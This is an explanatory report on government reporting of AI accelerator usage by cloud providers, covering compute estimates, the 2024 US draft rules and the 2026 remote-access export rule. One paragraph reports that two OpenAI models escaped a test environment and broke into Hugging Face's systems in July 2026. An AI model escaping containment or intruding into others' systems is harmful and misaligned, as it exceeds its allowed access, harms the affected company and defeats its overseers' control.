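# Reporting of AI accelerator usage by cloud providers to governments

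## What would cloud providers report, and why would governments want it?

Under AI accelerator usage reporting, cloud providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, tell a government who uses those chips, how many they use, and for how long. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of the largest AI models run tens of thousands of accelerators at once, and many rent them instead of buying. Because cloud providers bill for this use, they already have fairly good records of who is doing large-scale AI work. Governments have been debating since at least 2023 how much of this information they should receive, and on what terms.

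Chips attract interest because they are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and compute (computing power) as the three technical inputs. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Accelerators are physical objects that come from very few manufacturers, sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity, and their owner can refuse to let someone use them. The paper also warns that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and that some small, specialised systems could be dangerous too. This matters most when a government has to pick a threshold.

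### Chips, landlords and units

Most large accelerator jobs are either training or inference. In training, a model learns from a huge dataset. Training a leading model uses thousands of chips, connected by a fast network, for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks, often with many copies running at once. Developers also refine finished models with smaller training runs. The same hardware can do all of this, and an invoice for 10,000 chips looks much the same whichever job they ran.

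In the usual form of rental, "infrastructure as a service", the provider owns and operates the machines and the customer runs its own software on them. A colocation operator supplies only the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring and run their own equipment. Some technology companies operate their own data centers and train models in them. Someone who pays to use an AI company's chatbot doesn't rent accelerators, so the cloud provider sees only the AI company as a customer.

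A few units recur throughout the subject:

- A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to mix up. Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI in force from October 2023 to January 2025, used both: a total of 10^26 operations for training runs, and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for clusters.
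- An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated to a customer for one hour. It is the usual unit of billing.
- Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves.
- Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a single chip. It multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers involved, so that chips with different strengths become comparable. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, comes to a little under 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. It measures capacity and carries no information about use.

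### From invoice to FLOP

The basic calculation is short:

compute used (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilization × time (seconds)

The number of chips and the time come from the bill. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specification, but it depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia, for example, rates the H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit ones. Utilization does not appear on the bill, so a provider has to measure or assume it. It is always below 100 percent because chips stand idle while data arrives from memory, other chips finish their share, or someone replaces a broken machine.

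*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators, estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization to reach the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. With Nvidia's 16-bit figure, however, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations for that example. About 38,000 chips would be enough, or 60,000 chips for 57 days. The example's numbers give 10^26 only if each chip's peak is about 630 trillion FLOP per second. The estimate is still the right order of magnitude, which may be enough for deciding which customers to examine, but the discrepancy matters more if a legal duty depends on the exact number.

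The same example comes to about 130 million accelerator-hours, which no provider could miss. But a government that sets its threshold in FLOP also has to specify what utilization to assume when converting hours to FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million H100-hours at 34 percent utilization, but only 28 million at 100 percent. A customer billed for 50 million H100-hours would therefore be over the threshold if the government assumed 100 percent utilization, but under it at 34 percent.

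With utilization set to 100 percent, the formula gives the most computation the customer could have done at the assumed precision. It doesn't show how the customer used that computation. Heim and colleagues point out that the same chips could have run a single large training job, several small ones, or a finished model serving the public. They want providers to record speed as well as totals, because a customer could train a model partly at one company and continue at another without reaching the reportable total at either. The size of the rented cluster would still hint at this, since few customers need that much speed.

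### Keeping records, sending them, checking them, acting on them

Heim and colleagues separate four roles for a cloud provider that debates about "compute monitoring" often conflate. As a securer, the provider protects models and data on its machines from theft. As a record keeper, it collects and stores information about customers and their use of hardware, most of which it already needs for billing. As a verifier, it checks that a customer is who it claims to be (a "know-your-customer" or KYC check, familiar from banking), or that the job on the machines matches the job the customer declared. As an enforcer, it slows or cuts off access.

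Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a duty related to the four but distinct from them. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep its records to itself and hand them over only under existing legal powers, for instance in response to a warrant. They think routine reports to a regulator make sense for cases such as a very large training run.

The separation matters because the burdens differ. Records that stay with the provider reveal nothing about the customer to anyone new, whereas a report puts the same facts into a government database. Cutting off a customer by mistake can stop its business. Checking and enforcement can also exist without a usage report. In one arrangement that Heim and colleagues sketch, the law requires AI developers to notify the government before a very large run, and the provider asks for proof of that notice before giving access to the machines.

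Where a government does want usage reports, it has four choices to make: frequency, granularity, retention and access.

Frequency is how often the provider files, or what event makes it file. A 90-day training run can start and finish between two half-yearly reports. Granularity is the level of detail, which might be a total for each site or a figure for each customer, workload or chip. Providers bill some machines by the second, so their raw data are far more detailed than most agencies could use. Retention is how long the provider and the government each keep the data. Access is who may see the data, which could include one agency or several, police, foreign governments and perhaps researchers. Access matters for trade secrets because a monthly table of one laboratory's accelerator-hours would help a competitor estimate roughly when that laboratory's next model is coming.

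### What the data would be for

No single setting of those four choices suits every purpose. One purpose is to alert governments to very large training runs. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in models that take a lot of compute. To get warning, a government needs to know, while the run is still going, who the customer is, how many chips of what type they are using, whether a fast network links the chips, and how much use has accumulated so far. At present, governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union's AI Act, the US executive order and Britain's voluntary approach all relied on compute figures that developers supply themselves, with no independent technical check.

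For enforcing export controls on rented compute, the size of a single run matters less than who ultimately owns the customer, where that owner is based, and how much compute it has accumulated. US controls restrict the sale of advanced accelerators to China, but a firm that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country over the internet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) states that as of July 2026, US export regulations did not directly cover cloud access, though Americans who knowingly help train models for certain foreign military-intelligence or weapons purposes may need a license. This was the position before the US rule of November 2026.

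Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit to be used if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, caps how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. Auditors would calculate each customer's total FLOP from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. Because this is fairly intrusive, they would let BIS limit the audit to heavy users in high-risk countries. They think cloud companies would probably also need a system for sharing information, since a customer could stay under a cap by splitting its work among several of them. They concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute, a limitation that no audit would remove.

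Measuring national capacity requires the least intrusive reporting. Ministries want to know how many accelerators the country has, how busy they are, and whether universities and small firms can get access to any. Heim and colleagues think aggregated and anonymised statistics would be enough for this. Providers can report totals by site or region, by chip type and perhaps by sector without naming customers, and the figures can be months old.

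Investigators who arrive after an incident, by contrast, want detailed records about one customer over a short period, made before anyone knew that the period would matter. Investigations therefore depend on providers keeping records, and hardly at all on regular filing. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request and keeping the detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them.

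The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows what such a search might involve. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Usage records that tie machines to a customer could in principle help shorten that kind of delay. They would show who controlled the hardware at a given hour, but not what the software was doing or why, and it is unclear whether they would have helped in this case.

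### Pacing AI development

The newest aim on the list is pacing, the ability to slow AI development deliberately across companies if necessary. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing development but, as Nolan reported, did not ask any company to slow down now.

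The letter gives little support for usage reports in particular. Its full text, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, is about 150 words long and doesn't mention compute, chips, data centers or cloud providers. It calls for "technical and governance tools" without specifying them. The only monitoring it mentions is existing work on "frontier model releases", which happen after training is over.

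Nolan reports experts as saying that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown. Accelerator use is one of the few things an outsider could measure for that purpose. A 2024 list of possible compute policies by Sastry and colleagues included both required reporting by cloud providers and AI developers and, under a separate heading, changing the overall pace of AI progress. They disagreed among themselves about which policies were desirable.

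Pacing would also be the most demanding purpose to serve. An agreement between companies or countries would need totals for every large developer, across all its cloud providers and its own data centers, in more than one jurisdiction. It would probably need to cover inference as well as training, because the signatories would be worried about AI that automates AI research, and a trained model doing research is running inference. A duty to report only large training runs would miss this. Heavy inference may not be easy to spot, however. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers the related problem of catching misuse from unusual inference patterns, and leaves it uncertain whether such use would be exceptional enough for a cloud provider to notice.

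The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws want to move faster than the letter. In a September 2026 statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Members of any such framework would want to know whether the others were keeping to it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks developed for export controls could later be used for international AI agreements, and would get a useful trial in the meantime. Ansari is more cautious about treaties, because the mechanisms they would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips, are the least mature. For the next few years, then, a pacing agreement based on compute would have to rely heavily on ordinary business records.

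### Why ask the cloud company?

There are few large cloud providers, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator can learn about many developers from a few sources. Heim and colleagues compare these providers to banks, which already keep records and check identities for the state, and note that banks far outnumber the companies able to host frontier AI. Providers can also screen out nearly all their customers by size before giving the government any names.

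Reporting is also attractive because providers already log which hardware a customer asked for and how long it ran. Heim and colleagues judge this billing information highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter, whereas customers can fake many identifying details, such as a billing address or an internet address. Ansari rates billing records and similar metadata "currently deployable", the top rating on a four-step scale. He goes too far, however, in claiming that Executive Order 14110 demonstrated that provider reporting works in practice, because the rule that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs was only ever proposed.

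Ansari names the two largest gaps in provider reporting: a provider's records do not cover chips that a company runs on its own premises, and nobody adds up one customer's use across several providers. Providers are also not always independent of developers. They have less reason than developers to distort the numbers, but Google is both a provider and a developer, and other large cloud companies have close partnerships with the laboratories they host. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the same duties to compute that a company uses internally, so that a firm could not escape them by not calling itself a customer. Such a company would still be reporting on itself.

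Developers can report information that cloud providers cannot see. Under the EU's AI Act, as the trade outlet PPC Land describes it, a developer (which the Act calls a "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, or once the developer expects it to, and must supply the estimate and the method behind it. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describes two ways to estimate the figure. One tracks the hardware, much like the formula above. The other works from the model's architecture, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, or word fragment, of training data. This method requires the parameter and token counts, which a cloud company normally doesn't know.

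The two kinds of report will therefore seldom agree, even when everyone is honest. According to PPC Land, the EU figure counts computation that contributes directly to the model's parameters, including generating synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. The provider's figure counts everything the customer ran on that provider's cloud, including failed experiments and customer service, but omits what it ran elsewhere. A gap between the two figures justifies a follow-up question but is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The provider's report is most useful for runs that the developer never declared, because checking the developer's paperwork can't reveal them. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying undeclared runs as a challenge alongside verifying declared ones.

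Chip sellers can report who bought the hardware and where it went, but that information quickly becomes outdated. Avellar and Grunewald describe a chain in which some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors and small resellers scattered around the world. Under US law, the original seller is generally not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knew of a plan to divert the chips. The filings BIS already holds add up shipments over time and do not show what is in a building today. Even perfect sales records would identify only the owner. If the owner is a cloud company, the chips may stay in the same rack for years while hundreds of customers use them, and only the company's own usage records show who those customers were.

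## What did the United States propose in 2024, and what became of it?

In 2023, no US law required cloud providers to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a solution borrowed from banking. Providers would track each customer's total FLOP. When a customer approached a threshold, set at about the level of the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, the provider would find out who owned and ran the company, check the answers against official registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and keep a record.

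Providers would give the government the names of only those customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, and most would not. A customer might match, for instance, because it had strong links to a country of concern, would not explain where its money came from, or wanted far more compute than the leading models needed. Providers would not look at customers' code or data.

Egan and Heim offered this partly as an alternative to banning Chinese customers from American clouds, as a bill in Congress would have done. They thought a ban would take business from American companies and push Chinese developers towards their own hardware. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time, whereas a country cannot take back a chip it has exported.

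Egan and Heim also found reasons to worry in the banking comparison. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same with compute. They wanted providers to share information about customers, but antitrust law may restrict that. They also accepted that the scheme would miss small, specialised models, and they left inference out of it.

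President Biden ordered two kinds of related reporting in Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023. Cloud providers would report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and American companies would report on their own models and computing clusters. BIS published a draft rule for each in 2024.

### The January draft: foreign customers

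The Bureau of Industry and Security's first draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), added the new AI report to an older plan for identity checks. President Trump had ordered those checks in Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them.

The identity checks had no size threshold. Every American provider of infrastructure as a service would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses before opening an account, and verify the identity of the customer and of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent. The draft also covered free trials, as well as content delivery networks and proxy services, which have little to do with AI. A customer whose owners were all American would need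 no verification beyond establishing that fact. The draft was therefore much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, because it covered even the smallest foreign customers, but also narrower, because it did not cover American laboratories' training runs, however large.

The AI report was a separate duty. Under AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archived copy of the regulatory text, a provider would have had to report any deal with a foreign person that led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The draft gave no number for "large". BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

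The duty applied once a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction, and BIS defined "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that one was highly probable. BIS could infer that awareness if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. But BIS left providers to work out how to recognise a covered run, and it asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was carrying one out.

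The provider would then have 15 calendar days to report. Because BIS counted proposed transactions as well as completed ones, a report could arrive before training began. It would contain:

- the customer's name, address and ultimate owner, its payment details (down to credit card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets), and the internet addresses from which it had used the account, with dates and times;
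- the estimated number of operations in the run, its expected start and end dates, and the model of accelerator;
- the policies for protecting the trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and any incidents in the previous four years in which someone had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

A cloud provider wouldn't normally have some of this information. It would have to ask the customer about past thefts, and probably about the expected number of operations too. BIS did not list the number of accelerators or the accelerator-hours, which a provider does know. Without these figures, it would have been hard to check the customer's estimate, since anything from about 13,000 H100s at full speed to 38,000 at 34 percent utilization could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. BIS could have asked for them, since the draft allowed follow-up questions with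 another 15 days to answer. The draft did not require regular updates on how much compute the run had used.

The draft included examples for some awkward cases. If an American company paid for a stake in a foreign AI developer partly with cloud credits, and had reason to believe the developer would use them to train a covered model, it would have to report the deal. If a training run started below the technical conditions and later looked likely to meet them, it would become reportable at that point. In the only example that mentioned colocation operators, an American company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in a colocation operator's building. The company would have to report the training, and the operator would not.

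Resellers were a harder problem, because a foreign company can rent machines from an American provider and rent them out again to customers the provider does not know. BIS proposed to make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider would have to require its resellers to check customers' identities and to report covered training runs to it within 15 days, and it would pass those reports to the government within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to comply and did not fix the problem, the provider would have to stop supplying it. BIS decided not to treat foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers, after several commenters argued that this would go beyond the 2021 order.

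Each provider would also certify its identity program to the Commerce Department once a year. The certification would cover the number of customers, the names of foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts with unverified owners, and the tools the provider used to detect reportable training runs. A provider with a good program for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the AI reports. Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

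BIS estimated that the draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure is its count of core cloud providers. The upper one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though BIS conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud infrastructure. DataBreachToday, a trade publication, reported that the Commerce Department expected setting up, updating and certifying the identity programs to cost up to $170 million a year. The AI reports would presumably have accounted for little of that, since very few foreign customers were training models at the relevant scale.

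### The September draft: developers and cluster owners

The second draft, published in the Federal Register (2024) of September 11, covered American companies and rested on a different law, the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to survey American industry to find out whether it can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on advanced AI models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were safe and secure. In its announcement, BIS also mentioned misuse by foreign adversaries.

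A company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

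The second threshold comes to about 100,000 H100s by Nvidia's 16-bit figure. The executive order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS raised the speed and dropped the single data center condition, so a company could not avoid the rule by spreading one cluster over several sites. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is the usual convention. Otherwise, two companies could have reported figures for the same run that differed by a factor of two.

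Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. One sent on April 15 would include everything planned until October 15. The notice would be just an email, and BIS would reply with questions. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days for any clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to BIS.

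The questions would cover training activities and how the company protected them, who owned the model's weights, the results of safety tests in which staff or outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and other matters of safety or national security. For clusters, the executive order required reports of their location and total computing power.

The September draft would have required a cloud provider with a large enough cluster to report that it had one, and a developer who rented that cluster for a very large run to report the run. It would not have required anyone to list the cluster's customers, or to report how many accelerator-hours each one used and whether it was training models or running finished ones.

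The two thresholds also left a gap. A cluster of 38,000 H100s could complete a reportable run in 90 days but is well below 10^20 operations per second, so the developer would have had to report the run and the provider hosting it would not. The government would then have depended entirely on the developer's honesty, which is the weakness that reports from cloud providers are supposed to fix.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time, all of them large technology firms, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the minimum threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. That seems plausible for the emails and for answers companies already have on file, but it would be low if BIS's open-ended questions led to new safety tests.

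The government had already collected some of this information once. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a law firm's note on the September draft, reports that the Commerce Department had received initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. The draft would have made the survey recurring.

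### Objections to the drafts

Industry's objections to the identity checks began in 2021, when BIS received 21 comments on an early outline. BIS summarised the comments in the January draft. Most commenters expected the checks to be a burden and wanted BIS to weigh the cost against the benefit to national security. Some thought the checks were pointless because skilled hackers would get around them. Others warned that the power to cut off particular foreign customers or countries would drive business to foreign cloud providers. But many supported record-keeping duties, and some opposed any exemptions.

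In response, BIS dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers and let each provider design its own checks according to risk. These comments predate the proposal for AI reports, so they don't cover it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, filed a 12-page comment on the January draft on April 29, 2024, the last day for comments. It cites an article in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, about the Commerce Department's "Stored Communications Act problem". That act limits what online service providers may disclose about their customers, including to the government. It raises a serious question for the January draft, which would have required companies to send the government payment details and access logs without a warrant or subpoena for the particular customer.

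In the September draft, BIS asked the public whether quarterly reporting was the best way to get timely information, how it should collect and store data it called "extremely sensitive," and whether the thresholds were right. BIS argued that fixed dates would help companies plan while keeping the government reasonably up to date. The six-month look-ahead makes quarterly notices more useful, since a company would normally have to announce a planned 90-day run before it started. That depends on the company knowing its plans that far ahead. A run that it decided on in May and started in June would not appear until the July notice.

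The September draft concerned a handful of very large companies, and its main privacy risk was that someone might leak their plans and test results. Under the January draft, providers would have gathered identifying information on many ordinary foreign customers, but would have sent the government individual details only about the few training large models. Civil-liberties concerns therefore apply mostly to the January draft, and more to its identity checks than to its AI reports.

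### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Neither draft had become a final rule by then, and neither has since. AGORA, a Georgetown University project, still listed the January draft as proposed and not enacted in March 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* gives the September draft the same status. Because proposed rules aren't binding, companies have no duty to follow either draft, even if BIS never formally withdraws them.

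The Commerce Department could still finalise the proposed identity checks for providers' own foreign customers, because they came from Trump's 2021 order, which remains in place. In a March 2026 Federal Register notice, he extended the underlying national emergency over foreign cyberattacks for another year and named the 2021 order among the measures taken under it. The proposed reports on foreign customers' training runs, and the related reseller duties, came from the revoked order and would need a new order or another legal basis.

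Biden's order told BIS to collect the information covered by the September draft, but the power to do so came from the Defense Production Act, which a president cannot revoke. In principle, BIS could send out another survey under the act as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. The obstacle to repeating the 2024 survey is therefore more political than legal.

BIS tried a third approach on January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation, when it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which BIS issued without a draft but opened to comments, and it rested on export-control law rather than Biden's AI order. It would have required licenses for advanced chips going to most of the world and limited how many each country could receive. Data-center companies could avoid many of the limits by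 qualifying as "validated end users", which required them to meet security standards, report regularly to BIS and accept inspections.

Reporting was therefore a condition of getting chips, and applied only to companies that wanted this status. One version of the status required a company to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. BIS could check those shares from an inventory of chips by location, without knowing who was using them. Companies never began reporting. On May 13, 2025, two days before they had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The next section covers the rule's formal repeal, which is a separate step.

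## What must be reported about AI chips and rented computing power today?

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from renting, in third countries, the American chips they are not allowed to buy. The rule makes chip sellers and data centers find out a lot about who is renting what, but very little of that information goes to BIS unless BIS asks for it. A small part of the rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and ended the "validated end user" status for data centers.

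That is because the rule works mostly by requiring companies to get a license, or permission, before a transaction. Large rentals to Chinese companies now generally require one. The rule creates only two reports, and each is a condition of an exemption from the license requirement. Neither shows BIS how much a customer used its chips.

### How Chinese companies came to rent the chips

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the customer. This mattered little until the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to appear among the ten largest importers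 of American AI chips, according to a lawyers' blog in the National Law Review (2026). Companies built data centers there and supplied the computing power to customers in China.

BIS now says that some of this was already illegal. Since October 2023, exporting advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China has required a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the new rule's preamble, in which BIS interprets those words to include chips for a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company. A user is primary if it has more than 50 percent of total compute. BIS advises companies that violated the older control to disclose this voluntarily. The interpretation probably surprised many people, given the 2009 advice.

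The 50 percent test has no minimum size. A Chinese company that rents 60 of the 100 chips in a small data center would meet it. A company that rents 3,000 of 10,000 chips would not, but the new control covers that company.

### The license duty above 12 million TPP

The new control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. That is the capacity of about 758 H100s. The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in this group, including China, Russia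 and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

The data center can be in any foreign country, so a supplier needs a license to send chips to a French data center with a large Chinese customer, just as it would for a Malaysian one. The threshold is also fairly low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license. BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular transaction needs a license because of an unacceptable risk.

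BIS will review applications case by case. On paper, this treats renting more leniently than buying. Katten notes that, by default, BIS still denies direct sales to companies from these countries, apart from some lower-performance chips for China and Macau.

The duty also continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian data center buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shanghai. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no chip moves, and the operator needs a license. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in exporting them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers that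 deliver chips without a license must therefore warn recipients about the restriction.

Data centers that already serve such customers must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027 to keep serving them. The provision doesn't define its phrase "significant volume of compute power," but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP.

### Which chips count towards the threshold?

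The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several connected sites. Sites are linked if physical or digital networks connect them so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore from an operator that runs both sites as one system, the total is 800 and the rental needs a license. Large cloud companies routinely do at least some of this sharing between sites, but the definition doesn't make clear how much sharing makes sites linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document the method they use.

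Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same building would be well below the threshold separately but above it together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to combine their chips. Katten advises operators to track the capacity allocated to each customer group, which would mean counting unrelated customers separately. A cautious operator might still combine the chips rented by all its customers from the listed countries, since it would face the penalty for guessing wrong.

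The rule also seems to let a customer split its business between providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of two operators with unconnected data centers. Each operator would provide about 11 million TPP and have no reason to know about the other. Ansari found the same gap in provider reporting generally, and customer checks do little to close it unless providers share information.

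### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller doesn't normally know who will rent its chips, so the rule requires two checks. The data center screens its customers, including anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must then get enough information about that screening to show that it had no "knowledge" of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the seller to keep records of what it learned.

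As in the January 2024 draft, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The new rule adds that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping the chips.

This is a way to get information that BIS might struggle to obtain directly from foreign data center operators, because an operator that wants more chips has a strong reason to answer its supplier's questions. However, the customer details go to the seller, a private company that may have its own cloud business. BIS sees them only if it asks the seller or if someone applies for a license.

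The checks extend beyond the data center's direct customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed one, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. If a start-up in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing, the data center and its chip suppliers may have to find out about the client. To get this information, operators may need to rewrite their contracts with customers, who may need to do the same with their own customers.

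The threshold is hardest to apply in the case of providing models. Suppose a software company runs a model on 1,000 H100s for customers in 40 countries, a few of whom are Chinese. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips count towards the threshold or only the share used to serve the Chinese customers. To work out that share, the company would have to measure how much the chips are used for each group of customers, which aggregate TPP does not measure.

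### The monthly shipment report

Apart from the control on data centers, the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also describes a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

In the five countries, a shipment needs no license under this part of the rule if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centers in Malaysia, while BIS receives a list of what goes there. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the report, which the first National Law Review article to describe these terms, *BIS Targets Remote Access to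 Advanced Computing*, says must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the export-control classification, product name and stock number;
- the TPP, quantity and date of the transaction.

The report is due on the first business day of the month after the shipment. A report on a November 30, 2026 shipment was due the next day, while one on a December 1 shipment is due more than a month later, after the New Year's holiday and a weekend. Both deadlines are fast for a government report, so BIS should get a reasonably current count of new chips going to American companies in those countries.

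The count would not show who rents the chips after they arrive, or whether anyone uses them. It also starts with new transactions, so it would not by itself give BIS a full inventory of the chips already there. The exemption applies only to the license for sending chips to the five countries. WilmerHale notes that the data-center control has no exception for American operators. An American company needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, even if its supplier has filed every monthly report.

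### The report on recommender systems

The other report comes closer to a usage report, but it covers a use that BIS considers fairly harmless. The data-center control does not apply to computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must submit information to BIS online, which Katten says includes the customer, the aggregate TPP provided, and the checks the supplier performed.

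A company cannot use this exemption for any system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content. The word "exclusively" also means that a customer cannot rank products during the day and train a language model at night. But the reported TPP would be the same as if the customer only ranked products, so BIS could not detect the violation from that figure.

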